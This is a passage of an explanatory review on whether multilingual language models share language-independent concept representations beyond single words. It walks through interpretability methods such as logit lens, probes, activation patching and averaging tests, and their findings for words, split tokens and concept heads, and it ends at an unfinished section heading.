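# Do language-independent concept representations in multilingual models extend from words to phrases, sentences and idioms?

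## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

When a multilingual language model (a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages) processes the English word "cat" and the French word "chat", the two words may well lead to the same internal state. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found good evidence for a shared state when models translate single words. They tested only very simple concepts, however, and acknowledge that more complex ones might behave differently. Their result therefore does not establish a shared state for "the dog bit the man" and its Japanese translation, or for idioms such as "kick the bucket" and the French "casser sa pipe" (literally "to break one's pipe"), which both mean "to die" but share no imagery.

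The gap matters because developers train many of these models on very uneven mixtures of languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of the training text of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, against 0.17% for German and 0.13% for Chinese. Llama 2 can nevertheless handle both. Sharing would help to explain this, since a model could then use in Chinese what it learned about dogs and biting from English text. How much carries over depends on the size of the shared unit. If languages share only the concepts for single words, the model has to learn how to combine them separately for each language, and for most languages it has far less text to learn from.

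Capitals mark a concept, meaning what a word and its translations have in common. CAT is whatever "cat", "chat" and "Katze" share.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on teaching these ideas to non-experts, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Llama 3.1 70B. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the smallest Llama 2 the list has 4,096 numbers, in the largest 8,192. A stack of layers, 32 in the small model and 80 in the large one, updates these vectors one layer at a time. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Writing h(i, j) for the hidden state at position i after layer j, the update is

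h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + f(h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1)),

where f stands for the computation in layer j. Each layer adds something to what is already there, and researchers call the running sum at a position its residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares these streams, one per token, to addressable memory that the layers write to and read from.

The computation f has two parts. Attention assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current hidden state. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that attention moves and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward network often retrieves facts. After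 the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention at each word covers only that word and the ones before it. In "the dog bit the man", the hidden state at "bit" can therefore reflect the dog but not the man, who has not been mentioned yet. The Japanese version, "inu ga otoko o kanda", puts the verb last (roughly "dog man bit", with small particles marking who is who), so the state at "kanda" can reflect both participants. Because words that translate each other are no longer in comparable positions, anyone comparing the two sentences has to choose which states to use, such as the last one in each or an average over all of them, and the choice can affect the answer.

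### Four tools

The simplest comparison measures the angle between two hidden states. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes 1 − cos(a, b) as the distance between a model's states when it reasons in English and when it reasons in another language, layer by layer. A high cosine can have dull causes. Unrelated sentences may score high as well, so the figure means little without them as a baseline. And *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) warns that states in another language may resemble the English ones merely because both runs arrive at the same correct answer.

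A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. For example, they might use one to test whether the states for sentences about dogs and men encode who did the biting. A linear probe computes its answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, and training finds the weights. If the probe does well on new sentences, the states probably contain the information. Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which the same probe learns random labels, because its accuracy on those shows how well a classifier can do without any real signal.

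*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a probe can easily read a feature from a model's hidden states even if the feature plays no part in the model's output. A probe's failure to find a feature is also inconclusive, since a different probe might have succeeded. One way to test whether the model uses a feature is to delete the direction that the probe found and check whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy of the information.

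The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though it were the final state, to produce a ranking of next tokens at that depth. When Wendler and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to translate French "fleur" into Chinese, the last layer ranked the right Chinese character first, but intermediate layers favoured the English word "flower". The lens gives only a partial picture. Barez and colleagues explain that middle layers may store information in a format that the unembedding matrix does not fit. The lens also misses any part of a state that is perpendicular to the vocabulary's vectors, even if later layers depend on it.

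Longer units pose a further difficulty because the lens shows one token at a time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A newer method related to the logit lens returned the fragment "black", but the complete concept was BLACK HOLE. Most sentences have no single token that could stand for them.

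Activation patching goes beyond observation and intervenes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts about landmarks. Run the model on the donor prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and save a hidden state. Run it on the target prompt, about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". Then run the target prompt again, this time overwriting one of its states with the saved one:

h(i, j) in the target run := h(i′, j) from the donor run.

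If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change. In their example it did change, although the logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that state, so the lens and the patch measure different things.

The information that activation patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates information about the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates information about the prompt's language. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state it replaces was necessary.

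An experiment can give a negative result even when the component it tests matters. If the behaviour requires two components together, copying only one changes nothing. Other components can also compensate for a disrupted one, by about 70% in a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

These tools all require access to hidden states, so outside researchers mostly apply them to open models.

### Three strengths of "language-independent"

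Researchers use "language-independent", "language-agnostic" and "shared" for findings of quite different strength. The weakest finding is that hidden states are similar across languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a finding of this kind for parallel sentences (translations of the same sentence). Their hidden states start in separate regions for each language and move closer together towards the middle layers, though Japanese and Korean do not fully join the other languages.

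The finding is stronger if one probe works across languages. If the who-bit-whom probe is trained only on English, German and Chinese but also works on Japanese, this suggests that the information lies along much the same direction in all four languages. The success might still come from something superficial that translations tend to share, such as a name or a number, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

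The strongest finding is interchangeability, where a state from the Japanese sentence replaces the corresponding state in a run on another language and the model still produces the right output. Only interchangeability directly tests for a language-independent representation in the full sense, which is a state, or part of one, that carries a meaning in the same form whatever the input language and that the model can use for output in any language.

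The three cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Dumas and colleagues consider the possibility that a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. In that case, the whole states for "cat" and "chat" could have only a moderate cosine similarity even if their concept parts were identical. Two states might also be nearly parallel but differ in the small component that later layers need. A successful swap is evidence only about what the prompt tests. If swapping a Japanese state into an English prompt makes the model produce the word "dog", this shows that the concept of the dog carried over, but not that its role as the biter did.

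### What changes when the unit gets longer

Most phrases and sentences are compositional: their meaning follows from the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. The combination is difficult to represent because sentences such as "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that only added up the vectors for DOG, BITE and MAN would end with the same vector for both. Gong and colleagues make the same point about "black hole" and "hole black".

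Models evidently do something better than adding, even when combining pieces of a single word. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each in two (such as "air" and "port"), and derived a vector for the whole word from the model's states slightly later in the text. In five models, this vector matched the ordinary vector for the unsplit word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when using the first piece alone or averaging the two. This is good evidence that a model can assemble a unit out of pieces, but the test used only familiar words whose whole forms the models had already learned, and it did not examine sharing between languages.

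Languages differ in how they mark who did what in a sentence. If a dog bites someone, English marks the biter by word order and Japanese marks it with the particle "ga". A model could process the two sentences differently and still form the same representation of their meaning, with DOG bound to the role of biter. It could also form a separate representation for each language. Finding language-specific mechanisms for grammar therefore does not settle whether the representation of the combined meaning is shared.

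The meaning of some word groups cannot be built from the meanings of their words. A multi-word expression is a group of words that behaves as one unit in meaning or grammar, such as "by and large" or "traffic light". An idiom is a multi-word expression whose usual, figurative reading does not follow from its literal one. For example, the meanings of the words in "kick the bucket" do not combine to give the concept DIE, so a model has to have learned the meaning of the whole phrase. It also has to tell from context when the phrase is meant literally.

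Idioms match only partly across languages. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) notes that "bad apple" has a near-exact Turkish counterpart ("rotten apple"), while "bear market" has no Turkish idiom and needs a paraphrase meaning "declining market". Where two idioms use different images, as with the bucket and the pipe, shared word meanings don't help. The model could only use a shared representation for them after retrieving the figurative meaning.

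### Three hypotheses

The labels that follow are coined here for convenience and are not standard terms.

*Full sharing* is the hypothesis that the combined meaning of a unit of any length has a language-independent representation. The English and Japanese sentences would share a representation of the whole event, including its roles, just as "cat" and "chat" share the representation CAT.

Under *word-level sharing*, languages share only the representations of DOG, BITE and MAN. The model combines these separately in each language, and the result is specific to that language. This is compatible with everything experiments on single words have found.

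Under the *spread-out content* hypothesis, a sentence's meaning stays distributed over its tokens, and no single state holds all of it. A model that predicts tokens has no obvious need to pack a sentence into one vector, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier position, such as the biter or the bitten, when it becomes relevant. The distributed pieces may or may not be shared between languages.

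The answer may well differ between phrases, sentences and idioms. A short idiom with a fixed meaning seems more likely than a long sentence to be represented in a single state.

### Neutral or English-like?

Whichever hypothesis is right, a shared form could still favour one language over others. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes the question as open, with one line of work holding that models "think" in a concept space centred on their main training language. Wendler and colleagues conclude from results like the "flower" one that Llama 2 works in concepts biased toward English, rather than translating everything into English internally. In the middle layers of the largest Llama 2, English words dominated the logit lens, but the states aligned only weakly with the vocabulary's vectors, at about 20% of the level typical of the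 token vectors themselves.

How strong the bias looks depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) finds that the plain logit lens gives more weight to English, while the tuned lens, a variant that learns a correction for each layer, gives more weight to the languages of the task. But the tuned lens isn't neutral, because it is trained to imitate the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it could erase the English stage they were looking for.

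*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds evidence, from both patching and the logit lens, of a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script before the target language appears. On prompts from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words in the lens rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Some of that English may come from the prompt. Other languages can also be prominent alongside English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model processed English recordings, 52.6% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

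Whether the shared representation is neutral or leans towards English could make a noticeable difference for idioms. If it is neutral, the French idiom "casser sa pipe" (literally "to break one's pipe") should activate only the concept DIE. If it leans towards English, the idiom might also weakly activate the concept of a bucket, from the English equivalent "kick the bucket".

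## What has been shown for single words

Dumas and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can use one representation for a word and its translations. They studied word translation because the task separates the concept to express from the language to express it in, both of which a hidden state might hold. If a model stores these separately, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other.

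### The translation prompt and the first patch

Each prompt gives five worked examples and then a sixth line for the model to finish. A prompt for CLOUD, from English into French, looks like this (three of the examples are missing here):

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
…
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The answer should be "nuage", which begins with the token "nu". Since a concept can have several names in one language, Dumas and colleagues looked up the names in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added the probabilities of every token that could begin one. For SHOP in French, they accepted "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique".

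Their first experiment used Llama 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. In their running example the donor prompt asks for BOOK, from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for LEMON, from French into Chinese. They took the state at the last token, which is the quotation mark that opens the answer, and copied it from the donor run into the same place in the target run, at one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

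| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | the Chinese word for "lemon" | target's | target's |
| about 12–16 | "limone" | target's | donor's |
| about 16–31 | "libro" | donor's | donor's |

A patch in the early layers changes nothing because the state at the quotation mark does not yet contain anything about this particular translation. Dumas and colleagues checked this with donor prompts made of random words in random languages, which have no right answer. Copying from those prompts did no harm up to layer 11 either. From layer 12, the copied state contains the donor's output language, but the model still has to retrieve the concept from the word earlier in the target prompt, so the concept is still lemon. By about layer 16, the model has begun to retrieve the concept into this state as well, so the patch transfers both the donor's language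 and its concept.

In this task, Llama 2 7B determines the output language before the concept. The middle stage is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the two computations probably overlap more. The order may be specific to translation. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order in factual recall. The order could also be different for whole sentences.

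### Two hypotheses and the averaging test

This patch did not produce the donor's concept in the target's language (BOOK in Chinese) at any layer. That left two explanations of how the model translates.

Under H1, the model represents concept and language separately. It determines that the output language is Chinese and the concept is BOOK, then uses a Chinese output circuit that works for any input language. Under H2, concept and language are always entangled. The state for "Buch" represents a specifically German BOOK, so the model needs a separate circuit for each pair of input and output languages, such as German to Chinese or French to Chinese. With ten languages, H1 requires ten output circuits, while H2 requires ninety translation circuits.

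Dumas and colleagues next moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. In the running example, they replaced the state at the French word for lemon with the state at "Buch", from a chosen layer onward. They included the later layers because the model seems to extract the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. This time the model output the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, provided the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. This still doesn't decide between the hypotheses, because under H2 the model could have identified the state as German and applied its German-to-Chinese circuit.

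The averaging test is meant to decide. Instead of one donor prompt for BOOK, Dumas and colleagues used several, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They then patched in the mean of the states:

h(p, j) in the target run := (1/k) · [h₁(p₁, j) + … + h_k(p_k, j)].

Here k is the number of donor prompts, p₁ to p_k are the positions of the last token of the word for BOOK in those prompts, p is the corresponding position in the target prompt, and j runs over the starting layer and all later layers.

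Suppose H1 is right and each state is the sum of a concept part c, the same in every language, and a language part l. The mean is then

c + (l₁ + … + l_k)/k,

so the concept part comes through intact and only the language parts blur together. Under H2 there is no common c. The mean would be a jumble of several language-specific codes, which none of the translation circuits would fit, and the probability of the right Chinese word should drop.

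When Dumas and colleagues averaged across languages, the probability rose above its level with a single donor. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which a language whose word the model maps badly to the concept is outvoted by the others. As a control, they averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, and the probability did not rise. The gain therefore comes from mixing languages, not from averaging itself. Averaging across languages also improved results in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual.

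In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues gave the model a list of words with their definitions, ending with a new word for it to define. They replaced the states at that word with the mean states of a different concept. They then scored the model's definition by its similarity to BabelNet's definitions, using a separate model that turns each text into a vector. Definitions written from the mean states were about as good as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or better. It made little difference whether the states came from translation prompts or from definition prompts. This is useful evidence that the shared code does not exist only while the model translates.

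### Gaps in the averaging argument

H2 predicts failure less firmly than the argument needs. If five languages had separate codes for BOOK, of equal length and at right angles to one another, their mean would still have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each code, and a circuit tuned to one of them might well detect it. In the main test, Chinese was both one of the averaged input languages and the language of the answer. The model could in principle have used only the Chinese part of the mean and copied the Chinese word, which is easier than translating a German one.

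The definition test partly closes this gap. The model's English definitions were good even though the mean included no English states.

The averaging test is good evidence against a separate code for each language or language pair, but even with a perfect design it couldn't distinguish a neutral shared code from an English one. If the model turned "Buch", "libro" and their equivalents into something close to its state for English "book", the mean of several such states would also be English-like, with less noise, and translation would improve just as it did. Leaving English out of the input languages, as the main test did, doesn't rule out this explanation, because the states would become English-like whatever the input.

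H1 and H2 are not the only options. A state might combine a large shared part with some language-specific detail, and averaging would preserve the shared part and remove the detail. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages could be entangled in subtler ways than their experiments can detect.

### Shared states during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test with stricter controls on 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for mainly European languages. They used 256 pairs of concepts drawn from 398 nouns with human translations. Some of the nouns are abstract or rare, such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine".

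In their main condition, Körner and colleagues left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For a target prompt from French into English, for example, the donor prompts cover all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. The model therefore cannot succeed by extracting the answer in its own language from the average. This control is weaker when Mandarin is the output language, because the closely related Cantonese stays in. They also had the model write out its answer and compared the whole word, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may start with the same token.

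For most language pairs, patching in the mean gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones at nearly all stages of training. This removes most of the worry about Chinese in the original test. It is also evidence against the idea that a model first learns each language separately and merges them later. Körner and colleagues found no long initial period in which English concepts worked and shared ones did not. Their earliest checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total.

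The output language mattered more than the input language. The patch helped most when the output was in English, less in Mandarin and least in Russian. This would be expected if the patch bypasses the step from input word to concept but the model still has to convert the concept into a word in the output language.

Some of the gains came from matching the dataset's choice between valid translations, not from translating better. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without the patch and as "attorney", the answer in the dataset, with it. The patch similarly changed the translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". It also discouraged copying, so that French "tour", which the model had left unchanged in English, became "tower".

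These changes are consistent with a shared code. Few languages use one word for both lawyers and avocados, so averaging over many languages keeps the sense the words share and loses the other. But the patched model received extra information about which sense the experimenters wanted, so a higher score does not mean that the mean state represents the concept better than an ordinary state does. Some of the rise that Dumas and colleagues measured may come from this extra information.

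Even when the patch fails to produce the exact word, it seems to move the model into the right area of meaning. Native speakers sorted the outputs (all of them for English and Mandarin, and those for 111 concepts in Russian), and near misses outnumbered plainly wrong words. Typical near misses were "dress" for SKIRT, "drink" for LIQUOR and "arrow" for ARCHER.

Körner and colleagues ran smaller versions of the experiment on two other models, Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, and found shared concepts in both. This is more surprising for OLMo-2, whose developers trained it on an English corpus that presumably contained other languages only by accident.

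### Frequent words and related languages

Sharing works better for some words than for others. Körner and colleagues found that, with English as the output language, patched translations were wrong more often for rare words. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, the patch did more harm than good.

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, looked at frequency and at distance between languages on a larger scale, though by comparing vectors rather than intervening. They collected 4,397 noun concepts in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai, and extracted a vector for each from ten models. They then asked whether one rotation could carry the whole set of, say, French vectors onto the English ones. With the French vectors as the columns of X and the English vectors in the same order as the columns of Y, they looked for the matrix

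W* = the orthogonal W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖.

An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a set of points but cannot change the distances between them, so it fits well only if the concepts are arranged similarly in both languages. Peng and Søgaard fitted the matrix W on 3,000 concepts and tested it on the rest, counting how often the nearest English vector was the right one.

When the researchers included the test concepts in the fitting, nearly all the models aligned well, which they take as a sign that the arrangements are close to identical. That probably overstates the similarity, because the vectors of Llama 2 13B have 5,120 dimensions, more than there are concepts. In so many dimensions, a rotation can match many pairs even when their arrangements have little in common.

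The results on new concepts are more trustworthy but vary widely. For abstract nouns, Llama 2 13B found the right English concept for 63% of French words, 26% of Japanese and 2% of Thai. mT0, a multilingual model of the same size, reached 34% for Thai, so the language itself doesn't explain Llama 2's low score. Some alignment exists without any rotation. When the vectors came from a prompt asking for a one-word summary, 59% of French concepts in Llama 2 13B already had the right English concept as their nearest neighbour.

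Abstract nouns aligned better than physical ones (63% against 50% for French in Llama 2 13B). Peng and Søgaard attribute this to frequency, since their abstract words occur on average about 104,000 times each in the English Wikipedia and their physical words about 29,000 times. They did not control for frequency, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. The result still suggests that the picturable words in the original patching experiments did not come from an especially easy category.

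### How English is the shared form?

The argument about English began when Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens and found English words in the middle layers of Llama 2. When the largest Llama 2 model translated into Chinese, no suitable word appeared in the first 40 layers, English words dominated layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word took over only in the last ten.

Results from another of their tasks suggest that tokenisation accounts for part of this. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word rose in the lens alongside its English equivalent, whereas in the other languages the English word rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when the model has a token for the whole word. The lens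 ranks single tokens, so a concept that has a one-token name in English but not in Russian will tend to show up in English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger dependence on English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four open models continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word the models produced appeared in the lens. For Mandarin, it did for 41% of the words from Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% of those from Gemma 2 27B, which they list as trained on English alone. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Words such as "du" and "le" seldom did, at least in Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 70B.

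The lens is known to favour English, so Schut and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence. It used steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to the hidden states during generation to push the model towards some behaviour, here towards a topic. To make one for LOVE, they subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love". They built such vectors from sentences in different languages and counted how often the model then used the topic word in a coherent sentence. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language and the alternative was a vector from that language. They reason that the source language should make no difference if the space were universal.

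That conclusion does not quite follow. A model that has read far more English may form more precise representations from English sentences, including language-neutral ones. English steering vectors would then work best because they contain less noise, even if the shared space is not itself English.

In a control by Körner and colleagues, the donor prompt had the model copy an English word, so the patch was an English state rather than an average over other languages. If the shared code were English, this patch should work best whatever the language of the answer. It did at first when the answer was to be in English, but when the answer was to be in Mandarin or Russian, it did no better than the average, which excluded English, and sometimes did worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages English, because the English patch was a single state, while averaging over dozens of language pairs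 reduces noise. In OLMo-2, whose training text was nearly all English, the English patch generally worked better than the average.

The most direct way to test whether sharing depends on English is to train a model without English text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, training a small model (12 layers and about 178 million parameters) on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They compared it with models of the same size whose training text was 20% to 90% English.

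To look inside, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces what a model's feed-forward networks compute from a limited set of features. Each feature is a learned direction meant to stand for one recognisable property. They scored how multilingual a feature is by its entropy,

H(f) = − Σ p_l(f) · log p_l(f),

where p_l(f) is the proportion of the feature's activations that occur in language l. After rescaling, a feature that responds to one language only scores 0, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 1.

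In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model that had never seen English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so English is evidently not necessary for shared features to form. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from small models, especially as the pattern was absent from their 4-layer ones. A high score also doesn't establish that a feature represents a concept, because a feature that responds to commas in every language would count as perfectly multilingual. However, they do trace some individual predictions, such as the next word after a list of the seasons followed by "are the four", and find features in the middle layers that several languages use.

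Training on more English still increased the overlap between other languages' features and English ones, from 77% when English made up 20% of the training data to 84% when it made up 90%.

These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Models form a shared code whether or not they learn English, and that code is closer to English the more English dominates the training text. Almost 90% of Llama 2's training text is English, so its shared code should be among the closest to English, and the representation of BOOK that Dumas and colleagues obtained by averaging may well have been biased towards English.

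How such a lean would affect meaning is less clear, because a state can be close to the English word's vector and still contain distinctions that English doesn't make. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Italian also distinguishes "azzurro" from "blu". A model that reduced everything to English concepts would tend to lose this difference when translating between Russian and Italian, but a model whose states only leaned toward English could keep it.

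### Limits that matter for longer units

The original patching experiments used a narrow set of words. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable English words, and the 200 prompt pairs in their first test covered only 41 donor concepts and 38 target concepts. Körner and colleagues widened the range, but only to other nouns. Verbs and prepositions, which help join nouns into phrases, have not been tested with this method. There is some reason to expect them to behave differently. Schut and colleagues found that models mostly did not route the little words in their study through English, and Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for determiners (words like "the") were largely specific to one language.

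Scoring by the first token is acceptable for "nuage" but would be nearly useless for a phrase. If a patch were meant to carry BLACK DOG into French, the correct answer would be "chien noir", and the probability of its first token would show only whether the patch had carried over DOG, not BLACK. Comparing whole answers, as Körner and colleagues do, solves that part of the problem.

Choosing where to patch is harder. Both groups replace the states at the last token of a word, assuming that the model has gathered the concept there. Even for single words, the replacement may be incomplete. When Körner and colleagues used the same pair of languages for donor and target, the patched translations were no more accurate than ordinary ones and sometimes less so. They suspect that information from the original word remains elsewhere in the run. A phrase or sentence has many more positions where that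 could happen.

Dumas and colleagues tested only very simple concepts and acknowledge leaving out those specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. The averaging test cannot be used on such a word because it has no equivalents in other languages to average. English speakers can still understand it once someone explains it in a phrase. A model might likewise build the meaning from shared concepts like FOREST and SOLITUDE, or it might have learned a separate German concept for it.

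## Phrases: how word meanings are combined, and whether the combination is shared

A model can build a meaning from parts or retrieve a stored one for any expression that spans several tokens, not just "Waldeinsamkeit". It has to build the meaning of a phrase it has never encountered, such as "the lopsided green kettle", but it has to retrieve the meaning of a name like "Neil Young", because the two words alone don't identify a particular singer. Researchers have studied retrieval in more detail than building, and mostly in English.

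### How a model reassembles a split word

Tokenisers split less common words into pieces that often mean nothing on their own. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how models recover the meaning of the whole word. For example, "unhappiness" can be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". On their account, attention in the first few layers copies information from "un" and "h" into the state at "appiness". Feed-forward networks then match the combination to a word stored in their weights and add a vector for that word to the same state.

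The attention weights in Llama 2 7B fit this account. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first during the initial two or three layers, and up to about 90% less after that. Single-token words attended less to the token before them at first, but more in later layers, presumably because that token was a separate word whose content still mattered.

To test the feed-forward step, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words in two, for example "eating" into "eat" and "ing". In 85% of cases, the state at "ing" came to match the model's ordinary vector for the whole word. This match rate fell to 18% when they deleted the feed-forward updates that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Deleting the same number of updates at random had little or no effect on the match rate. They also tested the model on country names split in two. It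 named the capital correctly 88% of the time with no deletions, 74% after random deletions and 41% after targeted ones.

A word such as "unhappiness" has no ordinary vector of its own for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the state at the word's last piece into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. Given states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored entry for these words. It might instead hold them in a form that later layers can use but that does not work as an input.

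Reassembling words from their tokens matters more in other languages than in English, because tokenisers split them more finely, in extreme cases into 13 times as many tokens as the equivalent English text. Kaplan and colleagues tested this reassembly in Arabic. For each of many multi-token words in Arabic Wikipedia, they made a new vector from the model's state at the word's last token and added it to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. The model then predicted the new one-token words with 40.2% accuracy, close to the unmodified model's 41.3% on the words' first tokens. So combining a word's tokens at the last one is not peculiar to English. They did not compare the Arabic states with those for English translations.

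Names seem to go through a similar process. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from hidden states in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a split word, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with the unit they form. The token information might survive in a form that a linear probe can't read, but the contrast with other tokens still suggests that the model processes the end of a unit differently.

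They used the effect to look for token sequences that a model stores as units. A sequence scores higher when its tokens lose information about one another and lower when they lose information about tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 44.9% were words or names split into several tokens, but the method missed more than 98% of the split words in the text. The list for Llama 3 8B included longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", which hints that a model stores some common phrases whole. They acknowledge that no reference list exists to check this against.

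They tested only names the models knew, so the results don't show whether the state at "kettle" comes to contain LOPSIDED and GREEN when a model reads an unfamiliar phrase.

### Copying a concept into another language

The attention part of a layer has many heads, each of which computes its own weights and moves its own information between positions. Some heads, called induction heads, copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", the next piece to reproduce, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has assembled the meaning of the whole word.

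Removing the concept heads made Llama 2 7B worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. After the token heads were removed, it could no longer copy strings of random tokens. When asked to copy a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it produced a paraphrase that began "I have reread my comments on his lines". The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on much less text.

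For the cross-language test, Feucht and colleagues used word translation prompts from Dumas and colleagues. In one example, the task in the donor prompt was to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the task in the target prompt was to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. They copied only the concept heads' outputs at the last token from the donor prompt to the target prompt. When they used the 80 highest-scoring heads, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

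Dumas and colleagues copied the whole state at that position, which never gave this combination of the donor's concept and the target's language. Copying only the outputs of selected heads can separate concept from language. Another set, the function vector heads, carries information about the task, and copying their outputs can change the language without changing the concept. A patch from French–English into German–Russian switched the answer to English, but the same kind of patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese failed to switch it to Italian, so the separation does not work equally well for all languages.

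Feucht and colleagues extended the word-level finding to words of several tokens by having the model write out its answer and checking the whole word. They did this in two Llama models, with three combinations of languages. Every item was still a single dictionary concept. A concept head might carry BLACK DOG in the same way by attending to "dog", but only if the state at "dog" already includes the meaning of "black". The experiment did not include phrases that could test this.

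### Building a meaning within one language

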